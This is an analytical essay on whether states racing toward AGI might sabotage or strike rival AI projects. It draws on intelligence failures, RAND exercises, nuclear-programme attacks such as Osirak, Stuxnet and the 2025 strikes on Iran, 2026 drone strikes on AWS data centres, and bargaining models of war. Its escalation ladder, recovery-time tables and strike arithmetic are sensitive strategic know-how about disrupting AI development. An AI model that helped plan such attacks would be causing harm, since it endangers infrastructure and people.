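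Much of the evidence for Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Saddam Hussein also left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, partly to deter Iran. A state behind in AI might likewise exaggerate its progress to deter a rival, and the rival might take the exaggeration as grounds for an attack.

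These cases show that a large, expensive intelligence service can be wrong about a programme it is watching closely. Historians remember them because they were important failures, so they do not indicate how often intelligence is wrong.

AI can now add errors to a state's intelligence about its rivals. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an incident that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).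 The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026).

One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship need not lead to war and the officials caught the error in time. But a ship's cargo is fairly simple to check. If a chatbot had wrongly concluded from stolen documents that a Chinese laboratory was close to superintelligence, officials might have had no quick way to discover the mistake.

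### What officials do with uncertain evidence

RAND ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times to explore how officials might react to such a warning. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the results. Participants, who were advising an imaginary president, first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company told them it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for government support.

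To assess the technical claims in both messages, participants had to judge whether 12 months was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage, and what the country could do with that advantage.

Participants' answers affected how much risk they would accept. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Others gave more weight to safety and would have accepted a smaller American lead in return for an understanding with China.

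Bypassing the usual procedures to save time could be harmful, because someone has to check an alarming report before anyone acts on it, as officials eventually did with the Chinese ship. A government that believed it had only weeks to respond would have the most reason to skip that check.

The exercises probably made the problem easier than it would be in reality. Participants received a report that named the programme's goal, budget and deadline, whereas a real intelligence service might have only a few hints from different sources. The six role-playing exercises suggest that advisers with the same evidence would recommend very different responses, though they can't predict what a president would do.

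### Whether a long period of doubt is dangerous

Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the dangerous ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, she compares them with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She warns that states in such doubt may come to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later.

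Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She would rather shorten that period, provided that governments can see enough of one another's progress through information such as published test results or the amount of computing power developers use. Companies and governments could also agree on common methods for simulating crises with their AI systems. Before ordering a blockade or a new weapon, a president could then get a forecast of how China might interpret it. Kreps accepts that these systems' errors could lead to escalation, and wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on how to handle their mistakes.

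The risk of a false alarm accumulates over time, which gives her argument some support. If the chance of a serious false alarm is 10% a year, the chance of at least one is 27% over three years and 79% over fifteen. But a faster race might make false alarms more frequent, because more would be happening at once and analysts would have less time to check it. If the yearly chance rose to 40%, the chance of at least one over three years would be 78%, about the same as over fifteen years of the slower race.

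Better information might not calm the rivals either. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams often take more risks when they know they are closely matched. Knowing that one side is far ahead may also be dangerous. By late 1961, both Cold War superpowers knew that the United States had far more long-range missiles. The most dangerous crisis of the period came a year later, after Nikita Khrushchev put Soviet missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that disadvantage.

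## How much delay sabotage can buy

A government that thinks its rival is close to building a dangerous system can try to sabotage the work, but how much this achieves depends largely on how quickly the rival recovers. A year's delay might give a lagging government time to catch up or negotiate, while a delay of a few weeks might only anger its rival.

### The ladder of means

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options against a rival AI project as an escalation ladder. The state would start with espionage to learn what its rival is doing. It could then try covert sabotage, perhaps using hackers or an insider to spoil a training run so that the finished AI is disappointing. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is wider hostilities, which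 could mean striking many data centres at once or threatening things unrelated to AI.

The paper does not estimate recovery times. Those in the table are rough guesses.

| Rung | What it damages | How soon the victim could recover | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The project's secrecy | Nothing needs repair, but the victim cannot get its secrets back | Usually hidden |
| Covert sabotage | A model in training, or the reliability of the chips | Days or weeks if the victim notices early and has a clean copy, otherwise months | Hidden at first and easy to mistake for a bug |
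| Open cyberattack | Software, cooling or power | Days or weeks for software, months for ruined equipment | Obvious, though the culprit may not be |
| Physical attack | Buildings, chips and power supply | Six months to several years | Obvious to everyone |
| Wider hostilities | Many data centres, or assets unrelated to AI | Possibly years | Open conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of a model on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft does not slow the leader. Stealing the model may be enough for a laggard that mainly fears domination, but it does not help one that fears the leader will lose control of its AI.

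Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to conceal tampering but also makes it hard for the saboteur to know whether the tampering worked. A disappointing model may result from sabotage or from an idea that was never going to succeed.

### Are AI projects easy to disrupt?

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage can delay a rival's AI project. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nothing can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. Security at most companies is weak, and only a few firms can make the advanced chips that a project needs to expand or rebuild.

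A developer could build its data centre underground, but by the paper's estimate this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool and even harder to enlarge, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction. The cost looks less forbidding now than it did in early 2025, given that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. For a company in a race, the extra years of construction are probably the bigger obstacle.

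MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would only slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run ended. They could then restore the last good copy of the model, losing only the work done since. Attacks on hardware may not reach all of a developer's chips, which may be of several types and in several places, under different operators. Staff could also limit the damage by turning machines off once an attack started.

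The essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed both sides' progress, but the essay reports no game in which sabotage or even physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, and the outcomes depend on what the designers and players think sabotage can do.

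Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre and train elsewhere in the meantime. New methods might let developers train a model across many smaller sites, and better algorithms don't need a large building. A determined government could also put its most important work underground.

A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting on the critics' article, replied that states are fully capable of crippling projects that need a vast concentration of compute, and that this includes all current large-scale development. That may well be true of any particular project, but the critics' claim is about what happens after the attack. A state could cripple the largest American data centre without stopping American AI development for long.

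### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long sabotage can delay a rival's project. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked these programmes or considered doing so. Many of the attacks took place during wars already under way. In 1943, for example, Norwegian commandos and then American bombers hit a plant in Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research.

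Israel's raid on Iraq is the best-known exception. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it, but the raid may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq now had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult, but ten years later it was close to having a bomb.

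Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid on Osirak. He is an unreliable witness, because his warnings about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion were wrong, but the programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War was large. Saddam might have started a large programme even without the raid, so nobody can say how many years the raid gained or lost. The raid clearly made Iraq's nuclear work harder to monitor, because French technicians and international inspectors had been able to visit Osirak.

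Israel had a better result in Syria, where it bombed a reactor in 2007. Syria cleared the site and did not rebuild. But according to American officials, North Korea had helped build the reactor, and Syria probably could not have replaced it alone. The United States and China, by contrast, both have thousands of people who know how to train AI models.

Stuxnet is the closest nuclear case to covert sabotage of an AI project. This computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, which MIRI puts at 11% of those the worm could have affected. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The longer estimates came partly from American and Israeli officials, who had reason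 to view the operation favorably. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept expanding. By late 2013, it had installed around 19,000 centrifuges at its two main plants.

The June 2025 attack was much heavier. Israel and the United States bombed Iran during a 12-day campaign and destroyed or badly damaged its three working enrichment plants. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recalls that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described a setback of years, and that the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years a week later.

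People were partly answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that rebuilding the whole programme and making one weapon would take different amounts of time. Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran would need about three to six months to make a weapon. Afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By these estimates, the strikes added roughly six months.

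The estimate is how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it tried, so those six months do not run out just because time passes. The estimate was the same in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes. This favours sabotage, since Iran had apparently not won back the lost time. The estimate also stayed the same after a second American and Israeli campaign in 2026, which mostly hit other targets. Some analysts thought few major nuclear sites remained that bombs could readily and safely destroy.

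Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium may be why the figure is so low. Inspectors cannot account for about 440 kilograms of it, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and a former American intelligence analyst told Reuters that Iran still had all of it as far as anyone knew. The true setback could be larger than the estimates suggest, according to another version of the same story in Mahoning Matters. The former UN inspector David Albright thinks Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

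Iran responded by hiding more of its programme. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Israel believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time.

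An AI developer that lost its data centres but kept a nearly finished model would be in a similar position to Iran with its uranium. Replacing the data centres could take years, but finishing the model might take only a fraction of the developer's former compute. The attacker might not know the model had survived.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran has also carried out what were possibly the first wartime attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. All three facilities went offline, which disrupted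 banking and payments, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune.

Repairs have gone badly. On 30 April, an update from Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggested that full recovery could take nearly half a year (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

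The Emirates are better evidence than Bahrain of how long it takes to repair the damage from one attack. Six months after the drone strikes, AWS had given up on recovering the data in one of its three zones in the Emirates and was still working on the other damaged facilities, with no completion date. Bahrain is harder to interpret because Iran attacked it again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) describes Iran's July announcement that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure there. AWS has not published a separate account of the damage from each attack.

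Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its damaged data centers. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. This is what Wildeford and Delaney would expect. But training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running a bank's payment system, and spare capacity on that scale is scarce, so a developer might have to wait for it or outbid other companies.

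The lost data also qualifies MIRI's argument about saved copies. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attack destroys several facilities in the same region. A developer can go back to a saved model only if it kept a copy somewhere the attacker did not hit. Keeping such a copy costs little, so a careful company probably already has one.

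The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iraq and Iran made their nuclear programmes harder to hit after an attack, and an AI developer that survived a first strike would have strong reason to do the same.

These attacks hit general-purpose cloud services during a war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose Amazon because the company supported the American military. The strikes show how much damage drones can do to a data centre, but not whether a government would risk attacking a rival's AI project in peacetime.

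### Turning damage into delay

Suppose a strike removes 40% of a developer's compute for six months, and the developer's rate of progress is proportional to its compute. Over those six months it makes 60% of its usual progress, or 3.6 months' worth, so the strike delays it by 2.4 months.

The delay is the share of compute lost multiplied by the number of months until the developer replaces it. If the developer can move some of the interrupted work to other chips, the delay shrinks in proportion.

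| Compute destroyed | Months to replace it | Delay if no work can move | Delay if half the lost work can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 40% | 6 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 40% | 12 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 80% | 12 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |

The share of chips an attack destroys depends on how the developer has spread them out. If the developer has five equal sites, an attacker must destroy two of them to eliminate 40% of the chips. If it has one giant site and a few small ones, a single strike could destroy much more.

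Even the middle column may overstate the delay, because AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers. A developer that devotes 40% of its compute to research and 60% to customers could lose 40% of the total and still keep its research at full speed by cutting its service to customers by two-thirds. That would be very expensive, and might be impossible if the surviving chips were unsuitable for training, but a government that believed it was in a race for dominance would probably pay for it. Progress may also depend on more than compute. If the speed of research rose only with the square root of compute, the same strike would set the developer back about 1.4 months.

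Other effects could make the delay longer. A strike might destroy the only site large enough for a particular training run, forcing the developer to wait for a new site or redesign the run. Staff might leave, or spend months checking every system for hidden tampering. An intelligence recursion would also be more vulnerable than today's research, because the researchers would be AI systems that run on the same chips. Losing 40% of the compute would be like losing 40% of the staff as well as 40% of the equipment.

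Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A Chinese strike that delayed the Americans by 2.4 months would risk war and still leave China 3.6 months behind. If capability doubles every three months, American AI would then be about 2.3 times as capable as China's instead of four times. In the table, only the loss of 80% of compute for a year, with no way to move the work, delays the Americans by more than their lead.

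Much the same applies if China's main fear is that the Americans will lose control of their system. A 2.4-month delay gives everyone that much more time to work on safety, but the dangerous system still arrives. The delay would be more useful if the two governments used it to reach an agreement, though the attack would make negotiating harder.

A state could keep attacking. If it removed 40% of its rival's compute every time the rival finished rebuilding, the rival would work at 60% of its normal speed, and a project that should have taken 12 months would take 20. Slowing a rival steadily also lets a laggard catch up eventually, as an alignment tax does. But the attacker would have to keep finding targets while its rival dispersed them, buried them and improved its security. If the two sides sabotaged each other equally effectively, as the teams in the exercises did, the gap would not close.

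Sabotage is more useful to a leader, because any delay it inflicts adds to its lead. An American strike that delayed China by 2.4 months would widen a six-month lead to 8.4 months, provided China did not retaliate. A short delay can also decide the race when the rivals are nearly level. A country one month behind could move ahead by delaying its rival by 2.4 months, but it would fall a month behind again if the rival retaliated with an equal delay.

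## When attacking first looks rational

Sabotage often delays a rival only briefly, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival could start a war that ruins both countries, so two rational governments should prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) applies similar reasoning to war in general. War destroys lives and property, so some division of whatever two states are disputing would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to agree. A state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal once it is stronger, and each state has secrets that it cannot safely share.

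### Promises that a stronger state would break

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide a prize every year. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

Suppose A, one of two states, is about to become stronger. It has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance in any later year. The whole prize is worth 1 a year. Both states value a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting a war, whoever wins.

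If B waits, A will demand 90% of the prize next year. B will accept, because a tenth of the prize forever is worth 1, the same as fighting at that point (a 20% chance of winning 10, minus the cost of the war). That future is worth only 0.9 to B this year, so even if A let B have everything this year, B would get 1.9 in total. B attacks now because it can expect 4 from doing so.

A also gets only 4 from the war. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each, and A would gladly promise it. But a year later A could get 9 by demanding 90%, and B knows this. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

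In general, let p₁ be A's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, δ the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and c B's losses from war. B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. If A's chance of winning would rise only to 55%, the left side would be slightly negative and B would not attack.

The formula holds only while A's later demand is less than the whole prize. In the example, once war costs B 2 or more, A can take everything next year. B then gets at most 1 by waiting and 5 minus the cost of war by attacking, so it attacks only if war costs less than 4, which is two-fifths of the value of holding the prize forever. A nuclear war would surely cost more, so the commitment problem alone gives China little reason to start one over American data centres, but a much better reason to try something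 that would probably not lead to war.

B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to attack later. Both states already know each other's strength and motives perfectly well, so better intelligence would not help them. It would help if B could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in, because A would then gain less from its extra strength in negotiations.

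According to the online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, *Superintelligence Strategy* implicitly relies on this argument. Countries that break treaties usually risk losing trade and allies, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage risks nothing, since by definition nobody can punish it. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain such an advantage. Its rivals might be happy with this if they were certain it would share the benefits, but they would have only its promise to rely on.

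Preventive fears seldom cause a war on their own. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia was growing stronger and would soon push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Yet Fearon points out that the Germans seem to have hoped Russia would back down that July. He concludes that the fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that it is hard to argue it caused the war by itself.

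### Secrets, and the advantage of going first

Secrets can stop two states from agreeing even if neither is about to become stronger. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them, but revealing the plan would have spoiled it. Russia saw no need to compromise, and Japan went to war.

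A government that had hidden malicious software in a rival's data centres would be in a similar position. Demonstrating the software might persuade the rival to negotiate, but the rival's engineers would then remove it. According to Rendall and colleagues, if the software stays hidden, one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised, and both may expect to win.

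Going first can also be an advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war costs each side 0.15. Each state then needs a peaceful share of at least 0.55 to have no reason to attack, and no division can give both that much. If each state had a 50% chance of winning no matter who attacked first, each would accept 0.35, and many divisions would work. Fearon's general rule is that no deal is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. Here it raises that chance by 0.4, and the combined costs are 0.3.

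He doubts that real states often face this extreme case. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks the advantage of going first usually just makes other disputes harder to settle.

The advantage of striking first may be smaller for attacks on AI projects than for attacks on armies. When Israel bombed Egypt's airfields in 1967, it destroyed aircraft that could have bombed Israel. A state that bombs a data centre leaves the owner's missiles and hackers untouched, so the owner can retaliate in kind. The attacker would gain more if its rival's best hackers were AI systems running in that data centre.

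Each side's fear of being attacked can still increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could lead two rational opponents into a fight that neither wanted. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Suppose each government has a 10% chance of sabotaging the other for reasons other than fear of attack, and each percentage point of risk it sees of the rival attacking adds 0.8 points to that chance. If each side initially sees a 10% risk, the actual chance rises to 18%. When both sides realise this, it rises to about 24%, and it eventually levels off at 50%. If each point of perceived risk added only 0.4 points, the chance would level off at about 17%.

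Theorists disagree about whether rational leaders would behave like this. Fearon cites work by Robert Powell that found no such spiral between rational adversaries, and thinks two states whose only problem was mutual fear could solve it by talking. That is more convincing when neither side has a reason to lie, but a government planning sabotage would also say it wanted peace.

Powell (2006) argues that preventive and pre-emptive attacks share the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts so fast that the side about to lose it cannot rely on any later deal. For AI, the important question is therefore how fast power would shift. A lead that took twenty years to turn into military strength would leave time for many small adjustments, while an intelligence recursion that took six months might leave time for none.

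### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's model, a state grows stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear programme. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter the state from making it, and there is peace. If the investment is hidden, a state may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

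Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. An effective threat deters most states from starting a programme, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent. They apply this result to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The political scientist David Lake, whose account of the Iraq war they dispute, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thinks the model's main innovation is the delay between investing and gaining strength, which gives the other side time to attack. Preventive war becomes more likely when it would do the attacker little harm, when it would work well, and when the attacker is unsure what its target is doing.

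Covert sabotage of an AI project takes few resources, and outsiders are usually unsure what the project can do. On this model, states should therefore be fairly willing to try it on weak evidence. The theory's more comforting claim, that threats deter investment, fits AI less well. Threats deter investment in a weapon because the weapon is the only reason to invest. Companies build AI data centres mainly to sell services, and would want to keep building them even if a foreign government made threats.

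### The arithmetic of a strike

A government that follows this reasoning has to put several judgements together. Sabotage looks worthwhile if

belief × success × loss averted > direct cost + escalation × loss from war.

Belief is the probability that the rival's project would prove decisive, success is the probability that the attack would stop it, and escalation is the probability that the attack would lead to war.

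The table gives two invented cases. In both, the loss from living under a dominant rival is 100 and the loss from a major war is 200. For each case, the table shows how far a single input would have to change to reverse the decision.

| Input | Case for waiting | Reversed if | Case for striking | Reversed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the project is decisive | 20% | Never | 80% | Below 59% |
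| Chance that the attack stops it | 20% | Never | 70% | Below 51% |
| Loss averted | 100 | Above 525 | 100 | Below 73 |
| Direct cost | 1 | Never | 1 | Above 16 |
| Chance of escalation | 10% | Below 1.5% | 20% | Above 27.5% |
| Loss from war | 200 | Below 30 | 200 | Above 275 |

In the case where waiting is better, attacking has an expected benefit of 4 and an expected loss of 21. Even if the attacker were certain that the project was decisive, the attack would not be justified, because it would probably fail. In the case where striking is better, the expected benefit is 56 and the expected loss is 41.

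The chance of escalation matters most. Each extra percentage point adds 2 to the expected loss, while an extra point of belief or success adds only 0.7 or 0.8 to the benefit in the second case. An official who underestimated the risk of war by eight points could order a strike that all his other estimates ruled out. The direct cost hardly matters, so cheap sabotage is tempting mainly because it seems unlikely to start a war. For that reason, a government that would never consider bombing the building may be drawn to a hidden attack on a training run.

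The calculation depends partly on the chance that an attack "stops" a project, which is hard to pin down. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models attacks on computing power, finds that even extensive attacks would delay either country by only a few years. If the rival still finished later and dominated everyone, the attack would have averted very little.

Belief also combines several judgements, including whether the rival project will succeed and what would follow if it did. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by an analyst at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Suppose Chinese leaders were certain of that loss but thought the American project had only an even chance of succeeding. Their belief that they would lose nearly all their power would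 then be 50%, and with the other figures in the case for striking unchanged, they should wait.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can often investigate first. Suppose that, in the example that favors striking, a few more months of spying would reveal for certain whether the project was decisive. The government would then attack only if it was, and would avoid risking a war over a harmless project in the other 20% of cases. That raises the expected gain from 15 to about 23, provided the attack is still possible. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is more than about 35%. A fast intelligence recursion is so dangerous in theory because it could close that opportunity quickly, which gives even a doubtful government a reason to attack before it has investigated.

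### Which beliefs make war more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper later published by RAND, considers three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

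Their framework has four variables (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The simple strike formula leaves out the last of these, which can make a large difference. In the case for waiting, an attack carries a 10% chance of war. Suppose leaders believe there is a 9% chance of the same war even if they hold back, and that attacking would replace this risk rather than add to it. The attack then adds only one percentage point to the chance of war, so its expected cost falls from 21 to 3, below the expected benefit of 4. A belief that war may come anyway can therefore justify an attack that is unlikely to work.

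A country that already has AGI may be more inclined to attack than one that is behind, because it knows what the technology can do and its target is probably a smaller project that is easier to set back. It may also expect its own AI to help with the attack or to protect it from retaliation. A country that is behind has to act on rumours about a system it has never seen, against a stronger opponent.

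Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of a country attacking first is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe as well as what AI can do. The advice Predd and colleagues recorded in the Two Moonshots exercises depended on similar beliefs.

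Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that when advisers warn government officials how powerful AI may become, officials who take the warning seriously may be more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, because they might find out suddenly in the middle of a crisis.

### Games in which both sides choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models sabotage as a move in the race. In its first game, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage.

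Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the competition worse. In repeated rounds, the threat of later punishment often sustains cooperation, but it is weaker if a gain in one round makes a player stronger in the next, because the victim may no longer be able to retaliate.

Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to other countries. These dangers could create conditions for rivals to cooperate to prevent that spread.

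An invented example shows how such a change can happen. Suppose each country's payoff is 4 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Suppose also that every campaign of sabotage adds to a danger both countries share, perhaps because the victim rebuilds in a hurry and cuts its safety work. If each campaign lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.5, sabotage is still the better choice, but if it lowers them by 1.5, restraint is better whatever the other country does. If the reduction starts at zero and grows by 0.25 a year, sabotage stops being the better choice after four years.

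The answer depends heavily on the payoffs. If the lone saboteur got 8 instead of 5, because the delay let it obtain a decisive weapon, the shared cost would have to exceed 4 before restraint was the best reply to restraint. Nobody can measure these quantities. Models like Root's are useful for showing which assumptions lead to conflict, but a prisoner's dilemma produces mutual sabotage because the modeller assumes from the start that the lone saboteur does best. The strike calculation suggests that this assumption will often be false for two nuclear powers, since a successful saboteur may still end up in a war.

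Tan is more pessimistic than Root and thinks that fear of a shared catastrophe has no net effect on the decision to race. That argument does not fully apply to sabotage, because a country that stops a reckless rival removes one source of catastrophe. A greater shared danger can therefore strengthen the case for attacking. But much of the benefit disappears if the saboteur then builds the same kind of system.

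### Why leaders have held back

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over computing work that looks harmless.

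The first of these reasons also has a drawback, as Rendall and colleagues recognise. Officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy will not attack a rival to prevent it, but they will not take precautions against losing control of it either. Their disbelief could also end quickly. Rendall and colleagues expect a much greater danger of attack if it became evident that a rival's AI was improving itself at an accelerating rate. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war once it had photographs of the Soviet weapons.

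Taiwan might matter more than any deliberate plan to strike. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. The race would give both governments another reason not to back down, even if neither had decided that AI was worth fighting over.

The closest historical parallel is American planning against China's first atomic bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or destroying them in covert paramilitary raids. American officials also discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents and describes the huge intelligence effort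 that went with it. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev was not interested.

Some officials questioned whether a Chinese bomb would matter very much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study that forecast an overwhelming American nuclear advantage even if China acquired long-range missiles. According to the study, China would keep probing and supporting revolutions, much as it already did, and America's "present policies require no change". Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later.

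Other considerations also weighed against an attack, so the headline's claim that one study prevented a nuclear war is too strong. American intelligence on the programme was patchy. Analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used uranium, so bombers might well have missed something important. In the strike calculation, the State Department study reduced the estimated loss that an attack would avert, and the poor intelligence reduced the attack's chance of success.

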